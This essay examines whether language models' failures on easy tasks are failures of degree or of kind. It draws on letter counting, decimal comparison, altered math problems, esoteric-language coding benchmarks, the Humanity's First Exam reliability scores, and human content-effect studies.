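The sliding puzzle shows that "no evidence" is too strong. Nobody could have trained o4-mini on an example published a few days before its release, so its success reflected some more general ability, even if that was only the ability to write a search program. Success two years later would be much harder to interpret, because the model might have been trained on the example.

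GPT-4.5 had disappointed him, and he took this as a sign that making models larger no longer improved how well they generalize. He said that if scaling began to improve generalization again at its former rate, he would take more seriously the idea that it could lead to general intelligence. This has been hard to test because later models were often larger, but developers also gave them much more training in reasoning, so their gains cannot be credited to size alone.

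Sotala was initially 70 percent confident that reasoning models would not help, because he thought a longer chain of reasoning was no use to a model heading in the wrong direction. A reader answered that training on long reasoning might give models the feedback they needed to work around their blind spots. Sotala then thought of some general habits that a model could learn this way, such as going through its instructions one by one, or checking whether anything it had just written contradicted something earlier. These habits would have caught the errors in most of his examples, and he lowered his confidence to 30 percent at most. The concession matters more than the change in his confidence, because if models can acquire such habits through a kind of training that developers already use, most of the failures he collected are failures of degree.

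He had also expected models to keep improving on benchmarks without producing much that was new. That turned out to be wrong in mathematics. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) mentions a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem and solutions to several other open problems. In October 2025, after the models in the collection had been superseded, *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current AI progress models* still cited the collection as a sign that models lack a distinct human ability and are, in a sense, sleepwalking.

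### Marcus's prompts and Alexander's forecasts

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis described their tests of GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article published in August 2020. In one example, GPT-3 has to get a dining table through a doorway and suggests cutting the door with a table saw, which is a saw built into a workbench. Marcus and Davis had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of the same model, and dropped those it handled sensibly without keeping a record of them. The published prompts were therefore ones that a closely related system had already failed to handle sensibly. Marcus and Davis warned readers not to use the list as a benchmark, because it was unsystematic and contained mistakes and near-repetitions.

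After Alexander's small retest of GPT-3 in 2022, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had solved 15 problems that GPT-3 had failed. Luck is a poor explanation, because a model with an even chance on each problem would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 tries. But the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 better understood objects such as doors and saws or had trained on the prompts, which had been public for years. Since GPT-4 could already solve these problems, they are of little use for judging the models of late 2026.

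Alexander had predicted this outcome in *My Bet* (June 2022). He described a cycle in which a company releases a model, a critic finds trivial tasks it fails and says they require true intelligence, a larger model does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly less trivial ones. Marcus sees the same history as years of failure to fix the underlying problem. In February 2026, he wrote in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* that models "continue to make boneheaded errors", and cited a new review by researchers at Caltech and Stanford.

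That review, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), finds that models still cannot count reliably. It also reports that models had more trouble with the last digit of a product than with the first, though the last digit is far easier for a person because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. But much of the arithmetic research it cites dates from 2024 and is therefore better evidence about the models of that time than about current ones.

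In June 2022 Alexander also gave probabilities for his view. The first two forecasts have a deadline of 2030, while the others concern whatever system people eventually agree to call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Alexander's forecast | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Met in substance, though the wording leaves the verdict to Marcus |
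| A language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Open |
| AGI will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| The same, without a shift to the hand-built symbolic systems that Marcus favours | 66% | Open |
| The same, without any further paradigm shift beyond the bare minimum | 40% | Open, and doubtful if training in reasoning counts as a shift |

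The second forecast is the most relevant to brittleness, and it sets two standards. Alexander's example of success was a model that could beat a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's, and the leading models may well have reached that level already. "Few or no embarrassing errors" is a much harder standard, because a model that is right nearly all the time can fail it with one widely shared mistake. As late as April 2026, GPT-5.5 advised a user to walk to a car wash. Three years remain, and at the present rate of improvement 66 percent still looks reasonable, perhaps a little low.

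### Letters, decimals and long multiplication

"How many r's are in strawberry?" became the standard example of an embarrassing language model failure in August 2024. In an exchange reprinted in Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, the user spelled out the word and counted three, but ChatGPT still answered two. The usual explanation is that a model receives tokens instead of letters. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, found that GPT-4 used 22 different tokens to represent variants of the word with different capitals and punctuation. The model has to learn the spelling of each token separately.

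Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* reported that by December 2024 ChatGPT counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but miscounted the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. In August 2025 GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry". An informal test asked a range of models the same question 274 times each. Most were right every time. GPT-5's chat version was often wrong, though it was always right about "strawberry". In November 2025 Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to get wrong answers from the leading models by using misspelled or invented words. In January 2026 Dataconomy reported that ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.2, had got "strawberry" wrong again, while six other chatbots answered correctly.

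On 28 April 2026 ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users tried "cranberry", which also has three. One user got the answer "one", and when a journalist repeated the question for TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass...* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered "two".

Controlled tests are more informative than these anecdotes. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight openly available models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. When asked to count the characters in a string, Qwen3.5 models scored 70, 88 and 96 percent as their size rose from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without reasoning, accuracy across the models fell from 98 percent for English words that formed a single token to 46 percent for words of six tokens or more. Random strings were often easier than English, apparently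 because tokenizers cut them into smaller pieces.

These results fit the view that the failures are of degree, but performance on another task did not improve with model size. Models had to copy out the text between two character positions in a passage of several hundred words. The best model got 6.75 percent right, and the Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters both got 0.5 percent. A person would find this tedious but could do it by counting characters with a finger on the page.

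*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measures the length up to which each model counts correctly before it starts to fail. This limit differs between models but changes little when they answer in words instead of digits. It is therefore wrong to say that such a model can't count, and a single viral example of a miscount shows only that someone exceeded the model's limit.

The decimal error became famous in July 2024, when two researchers publicized it. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral all ranked 9.11 above 9.9. A month later, in the OpenAI forum thread *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible*, one user reported that the problem was fixed, while others still got the wrong answer. These conflicting reports may all have been accurate. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) found that a similar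 error in a small Llama model depended on the format of the prompt, such as whether "Q:" came before the question, and that an intervention inside the network fixed it.

This also makes the standard explanation incomplete. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (August 2026) still lists the error and attributes it to tokenization, because the model receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and compares 11 with 9. But putting "Q:" in front presumably leaves the tokens of both numbers unchanged. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that the correct comparison could often be read from a model's internal activity when its answer was wrong. So, at least in the models tested, the error looks more like a lapse than a missing ability.

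Asking which number is larger can be ambiguous, because 3.11 is smaller than 3.9 as a decimal but comes after it as a software version. In *Which one is larger?* (2025), a blogger asked about these two numbers because he suspected that companies had trained their models on the question about 9.11. GPT-5's reply persuaded him that he had worded the question badly, so he added "as decimals".

The clearest progress is in multiplication. In May 2025 *LLM Mental Math* (2025) tested 67 models on seven problems, from 12 × 12 to a product of two nine-digit numbers. According to *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, the share of models that answered correctly fell from 96 percent on the first problem to 10 percent on seven-digit numbers and zero on the last. GPT-3.5 solved two problems, and OpenAI's reasoning models solved six. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each solved all seven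 in all five attempts.

Part of that improvement may not be real. The software used in 2025 rounded the expected answer to the hardest problem, so it may have marked correct answers wrong. That problem also used the nine-digit numbers 987,654,321 and 123,456,789, whose product very probably appears online. But neither defect affects the seven-digit problem, which nine in ten models failed in 2025.

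Small models still make many mistakes in multiplication. In October 2026 Bolton and colleagues tested five of them on 16,991 products, none harder than a three-digit number times a four-digit one. Accuracy ranged from 25 to 61 percent. One Qwen model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93 percent of the time, against about 44 percent by chance. The model got the rough size right, and apparently some facts about individual digits, but not the exact product. Bolton and colleagues add that commercial models have improved, and often use a calculator or other tool for large numbers, but still make mistakes.

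### When a fix counts as progress

Suspicion about repairs began before ChatGPT existed. In March 2022 a post on a Columbia University statistics blog asked *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022). GPT-3 had once offered absurd explanations for meaningless correlations, such as that Donald Trump's tweets brought business to North Korea, but by then it replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The sudden uniformity was suspicious, but it did not show that anyone had patched that question, because training the model to be more cautious in general could have had the same effect.

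Testers can tell whether a repair taught a general skill by asking questions it could not have targeted. A model that learned to count letters from training on "strawberry" should also manage "cranberry", so when GPT-5.5 failed to, TechRadar reasonably suspected a fix for specific cases. Rabe and colleagues likewise published replies from January 2026 as evidence that companies had trained recent models on the question itself. One correct answer on "cranberry" would still have shown little, because that word is now famous too, so a tester needs many new words chosen at random.

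A model can correctly count the r's in "strawberry", the best-known test of this kind, and still fail most similar questions, as an experiment by Rabe and colleagues shows. They changed how a small model represents tokens so that each one carried information about its spelling. The original model counted two r's in "strawberry" and the altered one counted three. But on 2,450 other counting questions, the altered model was right only 27 percent of the time, against 13 percent for the original, and neither could spell a single word backwards.

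The change was still an improvement. Nobody had trained the model on the strawberry question, the gain extended to thousands of other words, and scores rose slightly on most of the standard benchmarks tested, few of which have much to do with spelling. The benefit equalled that of about 8 percent more computing power in training. Improvement on tasks the designers did not target is good evidence that they fixed a cause of the error.

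Some repairs fall between these cases. *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training* (Çelebi, 2025) describes networks that got fewer than 1 percent of four-digit multiplications right after ordinary training, because they had not learned to store and retrieve intermediate results. Specialized training solved the problem. There are about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a network that succeeds on random pairs after seeing a small fraction of them must have learned a procedure. But learning to multiply is little evidence of whether the network can count letters.

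In a discussion below *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), one commenter argued that once a test becomes important, companies work on it until a good score is no longer evidence of other abilities, leaving the model with one more isolated skill. The author replied that if a year of attention could remove any weakness, that would be important in itself. Both points seem right. Targeted training can make a model much more useful, and someone who needs letters counted has little reason to care how the model learned to do it. But the improvement doesn't show that the model will do better on the next unforeseen task.

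The effort needed to find a new failure is a better measure of a model's reliability than whether it still fails on old examples. The old examples became famous because models failed on them, so results on them could hardly get worse, and companies may have trained on them. New questions avoid both problems. At an error rate of *p*, a tester needs 1/*p* questions on average to find an error. *Current Limitations of LLMs* cites figures from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. On tasks that take a person four minutes, GPT-4 succeeded 29 percent of the time and Claude Mythos, in 2026, 99 percent. On average, a tester would therefore need between one and two of these tasks to find a failure in GPT-4 and about 100 to find one in Claude Mythos, a change that a list of solved examples would not show.

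Testers would have to keep the conditions fixed, including how easy the questions are for people, because critics can otherwise keep finding failures by asking harder ones. Someone would also have to count the attempts that found no failure, which users almost never do. Experienced testers learn where models are weak, so they may find failures in fewer attempts even as models improve. Marcus's bet on GPT-4 would have been useful if it had required such a count for that model and each later one.

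In such a series, the search for a failure should get longer for nearly every type of easy question, including types that nobody has publicized, if the failures are of degree. If they are of kind, it should get longer only near the failures that companies know about. METR's figures favour the degree reading, though they come from tasks on which developers work hard to improve performance. The "cranberry" failure favours the kind reading, since a journalist found it in a single attempt in April 2026.

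## Experiments that alter familiar problems and repeat them

Researchers take problems that models usually solve, change their surface or setting while keeping their logic, and measure how far accuracy falls. Swapping "strawberry" for "cranberry" does this with one question, and the experiments do it with thousands. Accuracy should stay about the same if a model works out the answers, and fall if it relies on the problems' resemblance to its training data.

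### What a drop in accuracy can show

A drop in score can also have more ordinary causes. New numbers may make the sums harder, or a new rule may be unclear, so that the model solves a different problem from the one the researchers intended. Scores also vary by chance. On a test of 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 95 percent will often score 93 or 97. And if the original problems are on the internet with their answers, the original score may be inflated, in which case the score on the altered problems is the more accurate measure of what the model can do.

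Researchers can deal with most of this by matching the difficulty of the two versions, checking separately that the model has understood any new rule, and using many altered versions of each problem. They also need to give both versions to people, who often find unfamiliar versions harder as well. The quantity of interest is then the difference between two drops:

excess drop = (model's original score − model's altered score) − (people's original score − people's altered score)

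Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95 percent to 75 when the problems are altered, and people's falls from 95 to 80. Only 5 points of the model's 20-point drop then need an explanation specific to models. Few of the well-known studies tested both models and people on both the original and the altered problems.

A large excess drop bears on the claims about mechanism and error pattern, but not on what the network can compute.

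### Names, numbers and small kiwis

The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, into templates in which a program could change the names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each problem and tested more than 20 models.

Most models did worse on the new versions, but some dropped much more than others. Google's small, 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell from 87 percent to about 79, while GPT-4o scored about 95 percent on both versions. When the researchers added two more steps to each problem, Gemma fell to about 42 percent and GPT-4o to 88, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, stayed at about 94.

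A second test added a clause that sounded relevant but did not change the correct answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, about 32 for GPT-4o, and about 65 for the worst-affected model. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

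Experiments that change names and numbers give weak support for that conclusion. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that much of the variation was no larger than chance would produce, and that the new problems tended to contain bigger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. By chance alone, the score of a model with 87 percent accuracy on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so Gemma's drop of 8 points is a little more than two standard deviations. That drop is probably real but modest, and GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell.

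The kiwi problems are much better evidence, since the drops are far too large to be chance and the added clause doesn't change the arithmetic. But school problems rarely include a number that the pupil should ignore, so a reader who knows the convention might guess that the small kiwis don't count. The Apple team partly answered this objection in advance by putting eight solved versions of the same problem, without the stray clause, in the prompt, and several models still went wrong. However, the study did not test how many schoolchildren would also subtract five, so it cannot show that the error is peculiar to models.

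GPT-4o also lost about twice as many points as o1-preview, which we would not expect if the errors came from something that all language models lack. Someone who thinks the failures are of kind can correctly reply that o1-preview's loss of 17.5 points is still a lot for a clause about the size of fruit.

More recently, Kim, Gu and colleagues examined whether the remaining errors are random. They tested several capable models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on templates of school problems whose numbers could be varied. On some problems the errors were systematic, with models failing repeatedly on the same sorts of version. By concentrating on the failure-prone versions, the researchers could estimate a model's reliability with up to 156 times fewer runs than even sampling would need. This reduction would be impossible if the model were equally likely to fail on every version.

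Systematic errors don't by themselves support the kind reading, because people's errors are systematic too. A child who is shaky on carrying will fail the sums that require it and get the rest right. But for those problems, Kim and colleagues' result does exclude the simplest version of the degree reading, in which a model knows how to solve a type of problem and occasionally lapses at random.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

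Changing a name leaves the task just as common. Counterfactual experiments go further by changing a rule that nearly always holds in the training data. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues made such changes to 11 tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base nine, where 27 + 62 is 100, and to judge whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped places.

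GPT-4 and the other models did consistently worse under the new rules, though usually better than chance. To check that the models understood the rules, Wu and colleagues added simple comprehension tests, such as asking for the next whole number in the new base. This is a good control that most studies of altered problems lack. Models that passed the test could still fail at addition in that base.

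Wu and colleagues also found that the models handled bases eight and sixteen, which are common in computing, better than bases nine and eleven. This suggests that the models' skill at addition was partly specific to the bases they had practised, because a general procedure would work about equally well in any base once the solver knew the rule. People's skill is also partly specific to base ten. The researchers thought people might do worse under the new rules if they were short of time, but would manage with enough time to work and check their answers.

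*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, varied the answers to problems while keeping the rule for solving them the same. One task was to decode a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues attributed the gap to the models' training to predict probable text.

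The same group repeated the test in 2024 with o1-preview. It did much better overall, but its accuracy still ranged from just under half on the least likely messages to over nine in ten on the most likely. So training in reasoning improved accuracy across the range but didn't close the gap. We should expect people to do somewhat better on likely messages too, since someone who has decoded "the cat sat on the" can guess what follows. But they should still be able to decode an unlikely message by checking each letter, and o1-preview often got those messages wrong.

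Lewis and Mitchell's test of letter-string analogies with a shuffled alphabet (2024) came closest to a full set of controls. They also gave the altered problems to people, whose accuracy stayed high while that of the GPT models fell sharply. This is an excess drop in the strict sense, but the two versions may not have been equally difficult, given Webb and colleagues' objection about counting.

These results come from models that are two or three years old. They established that familiarity affected accuracy even when the logic was unchanged. Finding out whether, and how strongly, that still holds for current models requires tests hard enough to challenge them.

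### Programs in obscure languages

In March 2026, Sharma and Chopra published such a test, *EsoLang-Bench*. They wrote 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and asked five leading models to solve them in languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change what is in them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can read in any direction. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play, and Unlambda builds everything out of functions.

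All five languages can express any program that Python can. But GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, had about 685,000 projects tagged as Python in May 2026, about 2,000 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. Companies also have little commercial reason to train models on these languages, which makes it less likely that a good score reflects targeted training.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no model scored above 11.2 percent with any of five prompting methods, and all of them scored zero in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. Repeated attempts didn't help much either. In Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 had a 5 percent chance of solving a problem in a single attempt and an 8.8 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts (pass@8). Sharma and Chopra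 concluded that the models had reached a real ceiling on their ability.

Three months later the same model scored close to perfect. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models work as agents that could edit files, run their programs any number of times and fix errors. For each problem, an agent could submit up to three programs to hidden tests. The study used the same 80 problems but left out Unlambda because it ran too slowly.

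| Language | GPT-5.4, best of five prompting methods | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

The difference therefore comes from the change in conditions, not from new training. One earlier prompting method had already let the model see the results of running its program, but for at most five rounds and without files it could keep and reuse. The agents had several advantages at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Still, the comparison shows that a low pass@8 can prove very little, because if a restriction causes the failure, eight attempts under that restriction will fail in much the same way.

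In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the best agents often wrote a Python program to generate the required code, and corrected the Python when the result failed. In one case Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed the tests. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus solved 27, down from 64.

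In Brainfuck, the models passed largely by translating the task back into their training distribution, though a human programmer with the same assignment would be wise to do the same. Translation does not explain their results in Whitespace and Shakespeare, which the agents could write directly. Sharma and colleagues found that the ban hardly affected results in those two languages.

The rarity of the languages can't fully explain the original scores either. Whitespace has 125 projects on GitHub and Befunge-98 has 86, yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and scored zero in Whitespace. When agents could run their programs, Whitespace became the easiest of the four languages, or tied for easiest, for every agent. Sharma and Chopra write that the languages are difficult by design and that this matters more than their rarity. The benchmark therefore does not hold difficulty constant. There is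 also no score for people who had only the manual and could not run anything, though most programmers would presumably do very badly under those conditions.

The agents' scores differed far more in the four obscure languages than on ordinary programming tests. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test based on real software faults, but their averages in the obscure languages were 11.3 and 99.7 percent. So a model can look as capable as another on familiar work and still be much more brittle. That brittleness belongs to the particular model and its training, since another language model doesn't share it.

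Sharma and colleagues also tried to find out what the weaker models were missing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 written advice to build a generator and test its parts, and it solved 12 Brainfuck problems, as many as before. With a small library of working Python tools that contained no solutions to the problems, it solved 64. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library. Sonnet could evidently use the strategy but not build the tools for it, and Haiku could do neither. These look like differences in degree of ability, which is what we would expect if the failures are of degree.

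### The same easy question sixteen times

Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts meant to be easy for people. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released it on 24 November 2026 with results for 18 models, which could not search the web or run code. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question, or seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

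The exam combines altering a problem with repeating it, and its scores use two measures that are easy to confuse. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. A model passes a family on the strict score, family pass^4, only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. Faisal describes the lenient score, family pass@4, as solving a family at least once.

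The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100 percent on the lenient measure, family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8 percent on the strict one, family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4 percent, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap, and it ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

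How the errors are distributed determines whether a score of 100 percent proves that the models have every ability the exam tests, and whether 85.8 percent reflects how often they fail to use those abilities. Suppose two models both get 97 percent of answers right, but one has a 3 percent chance of failing on any prompt, while the other always fails on the same 3 percent of prompts and never on the rest.

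| Score | A 3% chance of error on every prompt | 3% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 97% | 97% |
| pass@4, one prompt | almost 100% | 97% |
| pass^4, one prompt | 88.5% | 97% |
| All 16 answers in a family right | 61.4% | 88% to 97% |
| At least one of the 16 right | almost 100% | 97% to 100% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the failing prompts are scattered over many families or concentrated in a few. The two models are easy to tell apart on single prompts, because the gap between pass@4 and pass^4 is over 11 points for the first and zero for the second. But both can show a gap between the lenient and strict scores for families, so a gap alone does not prove that a model is unreliable. If the second model's failing prompts are all in different families, it will score 100 percent on the lenient measure and 88 percent on the strict one. Those scores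 are very close to what the best real models achieved, even though the second model has no unreliable abilities and either always passes a prompt or always fails it.

Asking the first model three times and taking the majority answer would cut its error rate from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent, but the second would give the same wrong answer each time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a small error rate can ruin a task with many steps. If errors are random and each step has a 97 percent chance of being right, the chance of completing 23 steps without an error is just under half. The second model would get through any number of steps that avoided its blind spots.

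### Where the real models fall between the two

The published scores for Astra allow a rough check. Astra got 97.8 percent of single attempts right. If its errors fell at random across all prompts, it would answer all 16 questions correctly in about 70 percent of families, but it did so in 92.4 percent. About ten families contained errors, and the overall error rate implies that these families averaged between four and five wrong answers out of 16. Random errors would have affected about 41 families, mostly with one wrong answer each.

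So Astra's errors are strongly concentrated. Four wrong answers in a family could come from a fixed gap, where one prompt always fails, or from an unreliable skill, where four prompts each fail a little more than a quarter of the time. These three scores are consistent with both.

The lenient score could in principle decide the matter, depending on what counts as solving a family at least once. If the model must get each of the family's four prompts right at least once, then a score of 100 percent means the best models had no prompt that they always failed. If one correct answer out of 16 is enough, a model can pass a family while always failing one of its prompts. The second definition fits the results better. None of the 12 models in Kelly and colleagues' main chart is below 98.5 percent on the lenient score, even though one gets only 18.6 percent on the strict score. A model that unreliable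 would almost certainly have more than a few prompts that it never got right, and under the first definition any such prompt would have made it fail the whole family.

If that is correct, the perfect lenient scores are weak evidence for the degree reading. They show that the best models could do something in every family, and the prompts in a family share their logic, so a model that can count the mugs in one picture has some ability to count mugs. But the scores don't show that it could ever count them in the picture it got wrong. The strict score does account for such failures, because a model fails the whole family if it always fails even one prompt.

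Rojas reports that 73 percent of wrong answers came from misperceiving images, including 31 percent from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23 percent from miscounting objects. Prompts with images made up 58 percent of the exam, so an image prompt produced on average roughly twice as many errors as a text prompt, if not more. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with visual errors than with errors involving text and symbols.

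That pattern makes sense if the model misreads the picture at the start, because more reasoning won't help if it has registered five mugs instead of four. It suggests that many of these failures lie in how models take in images, so they are poor evidence for either view of how models reason. The text errors are fewer, and more reasoning does reduce them, as we would expect if they were failures of degree.

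### Questions chosen because models failed them

The prompts are not a fair sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that failures look absurd. They made this selection in May and June 2026, using two versions of Gemini, two of Claude, and GPT-5.5.

This filter has a large effect. If all five models get a question right 99.9 percent of the time, there is a 2 percent chance that 20 tries will produce an error and put the question in the exam. For a question they get right 97 percent of the time, the chance is 46 percent, and a question that any of the five always fails is certain to be included. The exam thus contains few of the questions that models hardly ever miss, which must be the great majority of easy questions, and a disproportionate number of those they reliably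 get wrong.

The 85.8 percent figure therefore understates how reliably the best models answer easy questions. The true figure can't be calculated from the exam without knowing how many candidate questions the filter removed. The exam does support a narrower finding, that the best models of November 2026 still sometimes get simple questions wrong, including models that were not on the panel that selected the questions.

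The filter also complicates comparisons over time and between companies. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress on the exam over six months. Some of this progress was to be expected, because the questions were chosen to target the weaknesses of the models available at the start, and any later model with different weaknesses would score higher. Only one of the five panel models came from OpenAI, so the exam may be slightly easier for OpenAI's models, two of which had the highest scores on single attempts. Both effects may be small, and the progress may well be mostly real.

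The seeds were also filtered so that, as Faisal reports, at least three of four human raters had answered each one in the final set correctly. Choosing questions that people get right and some model gets wrong would make people look better than models even if the two were equally good on average. Despite this selection, the raters averaged only 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the 96 to 98 percent of the best models.

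Those figures may not cover exactly the same prompts, since the models also answered the variations. The raters answered only once, so there is no human equivalent of the strict score. If people's errors fell at random, a rate of 90.8 percent would mean 16 correct answers out of 16 in only about 21 percent of families. The real figure would be higher, because people's errors are surely concentrated on the harder questions, as Astra's are. But many people would fail a test that demanded perfect consistency, even on questions this easy. Researchers have to compare the errors themselves to find out whether people would fail on the same questions as the models, and for similar reasons.

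## The same problems given to people and to models

Most arguments from altered problems assume that the alteration would hardly affect people's performance. Psychologists had reason to doubt this decades before language models existed. On many reasoning tasks they find a content effect, meaning that people's accuracy changes with what a problem is about even when its logical form stays the same.

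### Cards, essays and even numbers

The best-known case is a task that Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, since only a D paired with some other number would break the rule. Most people pick D, but far more also pick 3 than 7. Fewer than one in ten of Wason's participants got it right, and in a later study mathematicians and mathematics students were right less than half the time. But if the cards stand for drinkers in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

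Beliefs also affect how people judge simple arguments. Many people accept that if all students read, and some readers write essays, then some students must write essays. This does not follow, because the essay writers might all be non-students. Far fewer people accept an argument of the same form when its conclusion is that some students are professors.

People also make errors of this kind with numbers. The psychologist Gary Lupyan reported in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) that some educated adults classed 798 as odd, although they had no time limit. A sizeable minority thought 400 was more even than 798. According to UW-Madison's *Even or odd*, they knew that only the last digit matters. So people can state a rule correctly and still misapply it to a number whose other digits are odd.

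Alexander's informal test of a five-year-old supported the same conclusion, though it included only one child. She scored 73 percent on Marcus's questions, and GPT-3 scored 63 percent.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same problems to people and to models up to about the level of GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen them in training. On syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, people and all the models were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. Syllogisms that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too. On Wason's task, people did not score significantly above chance overall, although those who took longer did better. The models were generally more accurate than people, and a realistic setting helped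 the models more than it helped people.

### Stew on the table

Formal logic is a specialized skill, so someone who thinks models' failures differ in kind can reply that people make these mistakes only on unfamiliar puzzles. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested everyday cause and effect instead. They wrote 433 short problems about where things are, what state they are in and which way people face. Each gave two options and asked for either the outcome of an event or its cause. They recruited 142 people online to answer 55 problems each, and 46 language models answered the problems too.

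People were right only 71 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They did well when soup was on the stove and Ali turned the stove on, which warms the soup. But when the soup was on the table, many still expected it to get warmer. The reverse problem was easy for them. When told that the soup got colder, they correctly inferred that it had been on the table. People also had trouble with compass directions. If a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, the painting is still north of him. People got problems like this right 58 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when what lay to the north was distant, such as Chicago.

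In a second set of problems, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only one object at a time. When Ali turned on the stove and there was coffee on the table, 79 percent of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1 percent answered correctly. This example is extreme, but the drop of at least 78 points is larger than any that irrelevant details such as the small kiwis caused in the models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested.

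Some of the errors probably occurred because people reasonably assumed that the stove was mentioned for a reason, and so that the stew was being heated. This doesn't explain why they mostly didn't assume the same about the coffee, since both problems mention the stove in the same words. The likely reason is that we expect to find stew on a stove and coffee on a table.

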